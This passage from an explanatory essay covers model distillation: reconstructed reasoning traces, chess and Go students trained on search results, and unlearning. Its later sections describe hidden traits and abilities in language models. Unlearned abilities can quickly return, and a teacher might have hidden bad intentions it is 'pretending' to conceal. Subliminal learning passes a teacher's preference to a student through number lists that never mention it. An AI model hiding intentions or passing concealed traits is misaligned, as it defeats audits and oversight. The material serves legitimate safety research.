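The first row is also open to doubt because what *TraceForge* calls Fable 5's real traces may be summaries. They come from a public collection, and *TraceForge* says that providers of the strongest models return only an answer or a short summary. If the traces are summaries, the experiment shows that reconstructed reasoning beats summaries, which is less surprising than beating real reasoning.

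In the third row, the reconstructor learned to reason from Qwen3.8-Max, so if it had supplied most of the benefit, students of Qwen3.8-Max should have done nearly as well. They finished 21 and 35 points behind the students trained on Fable 5's answers with reconstructed reasoning. Unlike the R1 comparison, this suggests that the teacher's answers contributed to the gain. But the Qwen3.8-Max student had begun repeating itself by the end of training, so part of its deficit may reflect a bad run. The comparison also doesn't include the student before training or one trained on the answers alone, so it can't show how much the reconstructed reasoning added.

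*Style over Substance* (2025) suggests that the content of the reasoning steps may matter less than expected. It compares students trained on real traces from a strong reasoning model with students trained on an ordinary model's text, to which the researchers had added only the structure and typical wording of such traces. The two groups reasoned about equally well. A student may gain a good deal just from learning to write at length, check its work and try again, especially if it can already do the mathematics. That would be releasing a latent ability, which requires neither the teacher's hidden reasoning nor a faithful reconstruction of it.

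### What reinforcement learning can build on

All these students were tested immediately after supervised fine-tuning. Developers of reasoning models usually continue with reinforcement learning, and a student's accuracy at the start of that stage poorly predicts its accuracy at the end.

A better guide is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is right. If a student has a chance P of solving a question in one attempt, then

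pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ

averaged over all the questions. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy.

| Chance in one attempt | Chance in 8 attempts | Chance in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 92.5% |
| 30% | 94.2% | Nearly 100% |

Moving a hard question from the first row to the second barely changes a student's accuracy, but it makes a great difference to later training. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average update from simple reinforcement learning is then

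E[reward × ∇ log p(y)] = P × E[∇ log p(y), given that y is right]

where y is the student's attempt and ∇ log p(y) is the change in the weights that would make it more probable. The signal shrinks in proportion to P. If the student tries each question eight times, a question in the first row produces a success about once in 1,250 rounds, and one in the second row about once in seven. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a solution that the student sometimes finds.

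Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) explain why distillation might help here in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. Supervised fine-tuning penalises the student heavily for giving a low probability to anything the teacher often writes. If a teacher solves some equations by factoring and others by substitution, the student has to give both methods a reasonable probability, and it may also learn some faulty mixtures of them. Its accuracy falls, but its pass@k at high k rises. Reinforcement learning penalises the mixtures but not the loss of one of the two methods, so it raises accuracy while possibly narrowing the range of questions the student could ever solve.

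They tested this on mathematics, averaging results across GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models whose reasoning was visible.

| Student | Untouched | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
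| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |

Distillation before reinforcement learning added 6 to 7 points to the final score of the Gemma and Llama students, and about 1 point or less to that of the Qwen students. The Qwen students came from the teacher's own model family and may already have had most of the abilities they could gain from it. As predicted, distillation raised pass@k at high k more than reinforcement learning did. Pass@k is less reliable in mathematics, because a student with 128 attempts can sometimes reach the right number by luck.

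### Summaries against full traces

Javaheri and colleagues then asked whether students need full traces to get this benefit. Qwen2.5-7B summarized the open teacher's reasoning, and a small Llama model with no special training expanded the summaries and answers into longer reasoning. They trained one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on the expanded text and another on the teacher's full traces.

Right after fine-tuning, the copy trained on full traces was ahead on the two harder tests. After reinforcement learning, the two copies performed essentially the same. Both beat a copy trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the gap hadn't closed merely because later training erased what each had learned from the teacher. The researchers found the same with two commercial teachers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, whose full traces they had obtained for comparison.

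The same can happen when a provider deliberately makes text harder to learn from, as antidistillation sampling does by altering a teacher's wording. A student trained on mildly altered traces did worse than one trained on clean traces, but nearly caught up after reinforcement learning. Only the most extreme setting, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%, did lasting damage to the student. Testing a student immediately after fine-tuning can therefore understate how much it learned from imperfect teaching text, including the bare and worked answers in the earlier matched comparisons.

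The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. All the tests were in mathematics, no student that went through reinforcement learning had more than 3 billion parameters, and replies were limited to 2,048 tokens. The expanded text was also built from summaries, which give a student more information than a teacher's answers do. In the open experiment, the researchers made sure each summary described every step and included its key results. By contrast, GPT-5.4 mini's summary for the vector problem contained no results, only plans such as computing one vector and then the other.

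### OpenAI's opposite result

Two months later, OpenAI reported that training on exact reasoning traces still worked better than training on summaries after reinforcement learning. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same model, and one learned from the reasoning summaries that users can see while the other learned from the full traces. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning and were tested on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws, and SEC-bench Pro.

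| Stage and reasoning budget | ExploitBench: summaries | Full traces | SEC-bench Pro: summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, about 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After, about 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| After, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% | – | – |

With the largest budget, reinforcement learning widened the gap on ExploitBench from 6 to 10 points and narrowed the gap on SEC-bench Pro from 12 to 8. In relative terms, both gaps shrank. On SEC-bench Pro, the student with full traces scored about nine times as high as the other student before reinforcement learning, but only about a quarter higher afterwards. Javaheri and colleagues would expect the relative gaps to shrink. Longer training might have closed more of the gap, or progress might have stalled if the summaries had left out something the student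 couldn't discover for itself.

The most obvious difference between the experiments is that OpenAI's student learned directly from the summaries, while the Llama student learned from reasoning that another model had expanded from them. In Trace Inversion, Qwen scored 19.8% on MATH500 after learning from GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, but 76.0% when an R1-trained reconstructor had first expanded the same material. OpenAI's student may therefore have learned less partly because the summaries were in the wrong form. OpenAI's result shows that a student gets less from raw summaries than from traces, but not what it would get from the same summaries after reconstruction.

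The last row of the table suggests that the token budget during testing also matters. With about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench than the student trained on full traces, presumably because it had learned to reason briefly while the other had learned a longer style and ran out of tokens. When the budget increased about thirtyfold, the summary-trained student's score rose by only 8 points, compared with 22 points for the other student. Javaheri's students never had more than 2,048 tokens, so their tests were unlikely to detect an advantage that appears only in long reasoning.

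The tasks and models also differed. A summary can hold the main results of a short mathematical argument, but it will probably lose much more of a long attempt to analyse a program, where the useful details may be which approaches failed and the text of the error message. A student with 3 billion parameters may be unable to learn such details even from a full trace, and the reports on OpenAI's experiment don't give the size of its student. OpenAI says it will repeat the test with other students and training procedures. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it hides its traces and published the result to explain why.

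An experiment could settle the question by training four versions of the same student, one each on full traces, raw summaries, expanded summaries and steps rebuilt from the answers alone. It would then test each version at several budgets as reinforcement learning continued. Only the last version would bear on output-only training. Both of OpenAI's students saw at least a summary of the hidden reasoning, as did the Llama student that caught up with its counterpart trained on full traces.

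## Students that learn from the results of search without seeing the search

Game programs offer a cleaner test of output-only training than reconstructed reasoning does, because researchers know exactly what the student saw. A chess engine reasons by searching through moves, replies to those moves, and replies to the replies, and scoring the positions it reaches. A student can train on the final scores without seeing any of the search, and researchers can then measure how well it plays.

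### Chess from 15 billion scores

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such a student in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Their teacher was Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, removed duplicate positions, and had Stockfish score every legal move in the roughly 530 million positions that remained, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

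Stockfish scores a move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score c into an estimated chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 c))

An advantage of one pawn converts to a 59% chance of winning, three pawns to 75%, and a forced checkmate to 100%. The researchers divided this scale into 128 equal bins and trained the student to predict the right bin from a position and a move. The target is therefore only the answer, blurred slightly across nearby bins so that a near miss is penalized less than a large error. To play, the student estimates the score of every legal move and picks the move with the highest.

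| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw worth half a point. The largest student, rated 412 points below its teacher, would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against it.

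The same student reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 when its opponents were mostly other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the ratings differ because people resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups rarely play each other, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

Memorisation can't explain these results. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, and solving a puzzle meant finding every move of the solution. About 15% of the ordinary test positions appeared there, mostly positions from early in the game.

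But the student had some help in its games. It sees only the current position, so the researchers added a check for moves that would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The student also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Since every forced mate has the same score, a mate in three moves looks no better than a mate in five, and the student could drift between plans. When the student rated all of its top five moves as at least 99% winning, the researchers had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them. The ratings from these games therefore reflect a little of the teacher's search, though only in positions the student had already judged as won.

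These two faults come from the student's input and targets, so they don't show that a network can't absorb the results of search. The student's tactical mistakes are better evidence of a limit. Strong human players who reviewed its games said it played aggressively and often sacrificed material for long-term gain, but they found that most of its losses to programs were each due to a single blunder. In one game it captured a pawn with its bishop and then lost the bishop to a simple pawn move, which a short search would have caught.

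Giving the teacher more time to search didn't help, at least for a small student. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish 500 milliseconds per move instead of 50, a student with 9 million parameters solved 83.3% of the puzzles, down from 84.0%. The student was apparently too small to benefit from the extra search, although a larger one might.

Part of the gap also comes from the student's design, which was close to that of an ordinary language model. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes networks built specifically for chess, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that such networks outperform theirs at a similar size with less computation.

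### Best moves without scores

Training a chess student on only Stockfish's best move in each position is the equivalent of training on a language model's answers alone. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a 9-million-parameter student this way and compared it with students of the same size that learned from scores.

| What the student learned to predict | Puzzles solved, same number of games | Relative rating, same number of examples |
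|---|---|---|
| Score of each legal move | 83.3% | +252 |
| Score of the position | 77.5% | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 0 |

With the same number of training examples, the students that learned from scores would win about 80% of the points against the one that learned from best moves. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this to the information a best move leaves out, such as whether the second-best move was nearly as good or would have lost the queen. They suspect that training on the teacher's preferences among all moves would close most of the gap.

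Some of the difference may also come from how much computation each student uses during play. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a student that scores moves runs its network about 30 times before choosing, while a student that predicts the best move runs it once.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a larger student, with 270 million parameters, on best moves alone. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of some kind than at the start of the game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. This let them test the student on boards unlike any in its training data.

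| Test positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the kinds of board removed from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

This student inferred the rules of chess from good moves, without being given them, well enough to apply them to unfamiliar puzzles. Its only illegal moves on those puzzles came in 4 of the 342 positions with a pinned piece, when it moved that piece and exposed its king.

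Good strategy carried over less reliably than the rules. The 22.7% for Chess960 understates how well the student played, since a starting position usually offers several good moves, but full games also showed a decline. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the student came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. In Horde it still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, although Black wins by capturing every white piece, an aim that never appeared in its training.

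On Lichess, by contrast, its ratings were about equal, at 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and memorised openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides. Stockfish calculates from the current position and loses much less strength. The smallest of Ruoss's score-trained students showed a similar weakness. Playing mostly against programs, it was rated 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960.

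### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program, learned the board game Go by acting as its own teacher. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) explains how it started from random play and improved in a loop.

1. A neural network looks at the board and outputs a probability p(a) for each move a, and an estimate v of who will win.
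2. A search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, 1,600 times per move, and returns more often to moves that look promising.
3. The program plays a move, choosing with probabilities π(a) that rise with the number of times the search visited each one.
4. After the game, training moves the network's outputs towards the search's probabilities and the actual result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

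The loss, apart from a small penalty on large weights, is

L = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

The network learns to predict how often the search visited each move, but its training targets leave out the continuations the search explored. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search then produces better targets.

After 40 days of training, Silver and colleagues compared several Go programs.

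| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without any search, the network was almost as strong as a program that had beaten a professional player with search. It learned all of that skill from search results and the outcomes of games. But the network alone was rated 2,130 Elo points below the full program. By the Elo formula, it would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, though ratings so far apart can only be rough.

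In chess, Ruoss and colleagues found the same kind of gap. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, was rated 1777 when it played the move its network ranked highest and 2470 when it used search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, was rated 2292 without search and 2858 with it.

These gaps reflect both what the student learned and how much computation it can use at test time, as in the matched comparisons of language models. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from search results, and it played much better when it could search again.

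Silver and colleagues also trained a network to imitate human experts. It predicted professional players' moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was playing better than it within a day of training. How closely a network matches a demonstrator's moves is therefore a poor measure of how well it plays.

### Future moves inside the network

A chess network could earn a high rating by using a huge collection of rules of thumb, or by learning to work out future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, investigated this question in Leela's network with its search switched off. They studied a version trained with supervised learning on an earlier model's search results, so it was a student in the same sense as Ruoss's.

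Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps a separate vector of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can therefore examine what information the network stores in a particular square's vector.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If each player's turn counts as a move, the mate is the third move. A network that works out the mate before it chooses the knight move should use information about h4.

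To test this, they used activation patching, which has four steps.

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability P that it gives to the right move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board, for instance one with an extra pawn. The alteration makes the right move bad but barely affects the smaller network's choice, so it should involve more than a simple rule of thumb.
3. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered board.
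4. Measure how far the log odds of the right move, log(P/(1 − P)), fall.

Replacing the activations on the third move's target square (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to whichever unrelated square had the biggest effect in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. So information about a future move was helping to determine the present one.

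They then looked for the connections that carry this information. One attention head, a component that copies information between squares, often connected the third move's square to the first move's. Deleting only that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights or rooks. The researchers blocked the relevant heads from carrying information out of the third move's square, so the network couldn't use them to compute what the piece would do there. In puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases.

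Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that tries to read the third move's square from the network's activations. It gives each candidate square y the score

h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t + c

where h_y holds the activations for that square, h_t holds those for the square where the first move lands, and U, V and c are learned. The probe found the right square 92% of the time. A probe trained on a network with random weights managed only 15%, so the small model wasn't solving the puzzles itself. A probe can show that information is present but not that the network uses it, which is why the patching results matter.

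The evidence applies to a narrow set of positions. The puzzles were hard, Leela had solved them all, and many involved sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The tests also followed only one line of play, while a search compares several.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs of the fifth and even the seventh move in Leela's activations, though the signs of the seventh were faint. In 609 positions where Leela was split between two good lines, he also found that disturbing the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as it would if the network were comparing the two. Cruz cautions that his tests can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

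### Right answers that the network doesn't give

Leela's network can also compute the right move and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's output stage to each layer in turn to see which move it would choose if processing stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the right move but the final output did not. When they repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles, they still found signs of look-ahead, though somewhat weaker ones.

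The right move involved a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and Leela usually replaced it with a quiet move. The later layers generally shifted its choice towards safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjustment led Leela to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved.

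This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but the recovery rate probably overstates its role. With the same adjustment, Leela solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment also made it better at finding sacrifices in general.

When the researchers ran the kind of search that produces Leela's training targets on these puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the targets didn't cause the network's mistakes. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network played the kind of move that works in ordinary games. Someone who tested only its moves would conclude that it couldn't solve the puzzles, although it had a latent ability to solve most of them.

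Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a similar case in a newer Leela network. White can give checkmate with the queen in one move, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the low probability of the checkmate to the network putting too much weight on defensive considerations around one of White's pawns. They also found largely separate pathways for different candidate moves, which supports Cruz's evidence that the network evaluates alternative moves.

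No one has reported running the same tests on Ruoss's student. Jenner and colleagues note that it resembles Leela in architecture and strength, so it may have learned to look ahead too, but it had a different teacher.

### Turning written steps into direct answers

The equivalent experiment with a language model is to let it reason in writing and then train it to give the result immediately. Yu and colleagues tried this in 2024 in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, using the same model as teacher and student. The student absorbed some procedures, such as rewording a question before answering it or ignoring irrelevant material in the prompt, but not step-by-step mathematics.

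The difference makes sense if the procedures the model absorbed mainly change how it reads the question. A single pass through its layers may be enough for that, but the fixed number of layers limits how long a calculation it can do in one pass.

Another line of work, implicit chain of thought, gives the student more help. In the original version, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng et al., 2023) trained a model to predict the internal activations that a teacher produces while writing out its steps. This requires access to the teacher's activations.

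The method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) needs only written steps, which it gradually removes during training. One example is 12 × 34 = 408, with every number written backwards so that the units digit comes first.

| Stage | What the student sees | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3, then 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 0 4 |

At stage 0, the student writes the two partial products, 48 and 360, and then their sum. Later stages remove more and more of this working until the student goes straight from the question to the answer.

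Written steps guide the student during training and give it space to work at test time. Gradual removal keeps the guidance but removes the space, and training on bare answers from the start provides neither. The success of gradual removal doesn't show that a student can learn multiplication from answers alone, because the student sees all the steps first. A developer whose teacher hides its reasoning can't begin at stage 0 unless the teacher's visible answers include the steps or another model reconstructs them.

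### Why multiplication is hard to learn from answers

Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. Column k of the product has the total

s_k = c_k + Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k

where c_k is the carry from the column before. The last digit of s_k goes into the answer and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the totals are 8, 10 and 4, which gives 408.

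When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the last digit of the answer depends on just one product of digits. The fourth digit from the right depends on four products and a carry that involves six more. A student that overlooks one of the four gets this digit right only if the missing product ends in 0, which happens 27% of the time with random digits. A partly correct method therefore gets little reward, though more than in parity, where a student that misses one position can only guess.

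*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) looked inside a model trained by implicit chain of thought and found that it had learned to connect the distant digits needed to compute each column. Ordinary training on answers did not encourage models to learn these connections. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, and the difficulty was in finding it from the answers. Building a suitable bias into the training fixed the problem for multiplication, but the study offers no general remedy.

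*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this explanation. It argues that the digits are far apart only because models read numbers as a single line of text. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. But the grid already contains the digit products, a part of the method that an ordinary student has to discover. A language model learning from a teacher's text rarely gets its problems in this form.

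### What made chess a favourable case

Ruoss's student learned a single task from 15.3 billion scores, about 100 times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. Those exchanges presumably covered many subjects, and each contains much more text than a score, so the comparison is loose. When Ruoss and colleagues used only 10,000 games, which supplied 17 million scores, students with 7 million parameters or more overfitted, meaning that they fitted their training positions at the expense of new ones. Even 17 million is more than ten times the number of examples in the largest of the matched comparisons of language models.

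The scores also reward partial progress. A student that has only learned to count pieces can roughly predict many scores, and it can improve by learning about exposed kings or advanced pawns. The answer to a mathematics problem, by contrast, is usually either right or wrong. A developer could create a more graded signal by having the teacher rate several candidate answers to each question, but the teacher would then have to produce more than its ordinary output.

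In chess, everything that determines the right move is on the board, apart from repeated positions and a few similar details, so the student can see nearly all the facts its teacher uses. A language model teacher, however, may rely on facts that its student lacks.

The domain is also fixed, with the same board, pieces and rules in every training game. Even so, the students played worse when the starting position was shuffled. Requests to a language model vary far more than these games do.

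A language model may need far fewer examples than the chess students did, because it starts out pretrained, whereas the students had to learn even how the pieces move.

Chess shows that a student can learn a demanding skill from the results of a teacher's reasoning without seeing the reasoning, and apply it to new positions. This doesn't show that a few thousand bare answers would teach a student mathematics or law. The closest equivalent in language would be training on millions of questions from a narrow subject in which a computer can check every answer, with several scored candidate answers for each question.

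## Behaviour that transfers without the ability, and traits that transfer without being shown

Leela's network sometimes worked out the right chess move but played a different one, so its moves understated its ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) built language models with a similar gap between behaviour and ability to find out whether a student inherits an ability that its teacher has but doesn't show.

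Unlearning means removing an unwanted ability from a model. Most methods fine-tune the model until it stops showing the ability, and a little more training often brings it back.

### An ability that the teacher hides

Lee and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second model, called the oracle, on English alone. They then trained a copy of the first model to match the oracle's probabilities for every next token, on both English and Korean text, until it behaved almost identically to the oracle. They trained another model the same way, but starting from random weights. In a parallel experiment with 300 million parameters, the wanted skills were addition and subtraction, and the unwanted ones were multiplication and division.

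Both students now behaved like a model that had never learned the unwanted material. To test whether either had the underlying ability, the researchers trained both students and the oracle on that material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and taking the best result at each point. The student that started with the ability recovered it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

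A developer rarely has an oracle, so the next teachers were models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. One method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens on unwanted material. A model with average loss L is as uncertain as if it were choosing among e^L equally likely tokens. On Korean text, e^L rose from 32 to about 240,000, while on English text it rose only from 139 to 147. In the arithmetic version, accuracy fell from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

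When the researchers retrained these models on the unwanted material, the hidden abilities soon returned. Fresh students trained on the same models' output probabilities learned the material much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it. The benefit was smaller when unlearning had suppressed the teacher's ability poorly. One unlearning method left the teacher with 7% accuracy on multiplication and division, and its student learned them faster than the other fresh students did.

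Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_student = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of random weights, β sets their size, and α sets how much of the original remains. More damage made relearning slower but took more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the student was as robust as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computation. On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, a milder version also slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. It lowered the model's general-knowledge score by about 5%, and other unlearning methods showed a similar trade-off between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge on that model.

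Students can learn abilities as well as behaviour. The fresh students started from nothing and learned to predict English, or to add and subtract, from a teacher's output probabilities. They missed only the abilities that did not show in those outputs. Hidden reasoning is a different case because it shapes the answers that a teacher does show. A hidden calculation can determine the number that a customer sees, whereas an unlearned model's Korean barely affects its outputs.

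The set-up also differs greatly from ordinary output-only training. These students learned from full probabilities, which outsiders seldom get, and started from random or partly random weights. A developer who buys a teacher's text usually uses it to train an existing, capable model. That student is more like the copy that kept its Korean, since training can change its behaviour while leaving older abilities in place. In the experiments on reconstructed reasoning, a brief retraining test could have shown whether this explains the Llama student's collapse in mathematics.

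*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a later essay by one of the researchers, suggests a use for the result. If a teacher model behaves well but has hidden bad intentions, a fresh student trained on its outputs might learn only what the teacher is "pretending to be". The essay describes its explanation of why this might work as speculative. The idea would also fail if the student picked up the hidden traits from the teacher's outputs, which sometimes happens.

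### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's preference from text that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. Tell the teacher, in a hidden instruction, that it loves wolves, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
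2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 examples.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining replies, without the instruction about wolves.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 wordings and 100 replies to each.

The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, named a wolf in 8.9% of its replies before training. After training, the rate ranged from under 1% to over 95%, depending heavily on the system prompt, a short text that comes before the user's message. The table shows how often students named a wolf when the system prompt was the same in training and testing, and when it differed.

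| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with the ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" (the default) | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The second student's preference for wolves almost vanished when the prompt called the student Qwen. Testing with a single prompt could miss a trait, or make it look much more general than it is.

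All these students used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (c/r) BA

The rank r limits how many independent directions the addition BA can have, and c sets its strength. With the default prompt, students named a wolf in 1.0% of replies at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, so they call it an artefact of LoRA. They add that Cloud and colleagues saw stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method isn't public.

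### Why unrelated text can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. The idea can be shown with a toy model that has two weights, u and v, both starting at 0. The model's score for "wolf" is 2u + v, and its score for a particular number is u.

Training the teacher to prefer wolves moves its weights in the proportion 2 to 1, say to u = 0.2 and v = 0.1. Its wolf score, 2u + v, is now 0.5, and its number score, u, is 0.2. The student trains only to match the number score, so its u moves to 0.2 and its v stays at 0. Its wolf score rises to 0.4, although its training never involved wolves. If the wolf score were −2u + v instead, the same training would lower it.

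For a large model, let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the outputs on some unrelated text respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs on that text change by about JΔ. A student with the same starting weights that takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's moves by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Comparing the directions of the two changes gives

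Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from its teacher, whatever the text is about. If a gradient step on some trait produced Δ, then the student's step also strengthens that trait or leaves it unchanged.

The theorem covers small steps and doesn't guarantee that the student moves far. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) makes the related point that the trait passes only if the weights that affect the unrelated text also matter for the questions that reveal the trait. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed. In the wolf experiment, an instruction gave the teacher its preference, so the theorem suggests why transfer might happen there but doesn't strictly apply.

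Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network that encodes a preference as arbitrary patterns of numbers. Only a student with nearly the same network could recover the preference from those patterns. This would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments.

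More recent work has found transfer without a shared start. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) paired a teacher built from the open model Pythia with a student built from another, RedPajama, which shared only the scheme for dividing text into tokens. Across eight combinations of settings, students from a different base model acquired the trait at least as well as students from the teacher's own. The study suggests that models trained on similar text represent tokens in similar ways, which gives the trait a second way to transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, the training text and its order, the model's size and its architecture, and found that none of them had to match. Some of the tokens that carried the preference may have been related to it in meaning, so this kind of transfer may be easier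 to explain than the original one.

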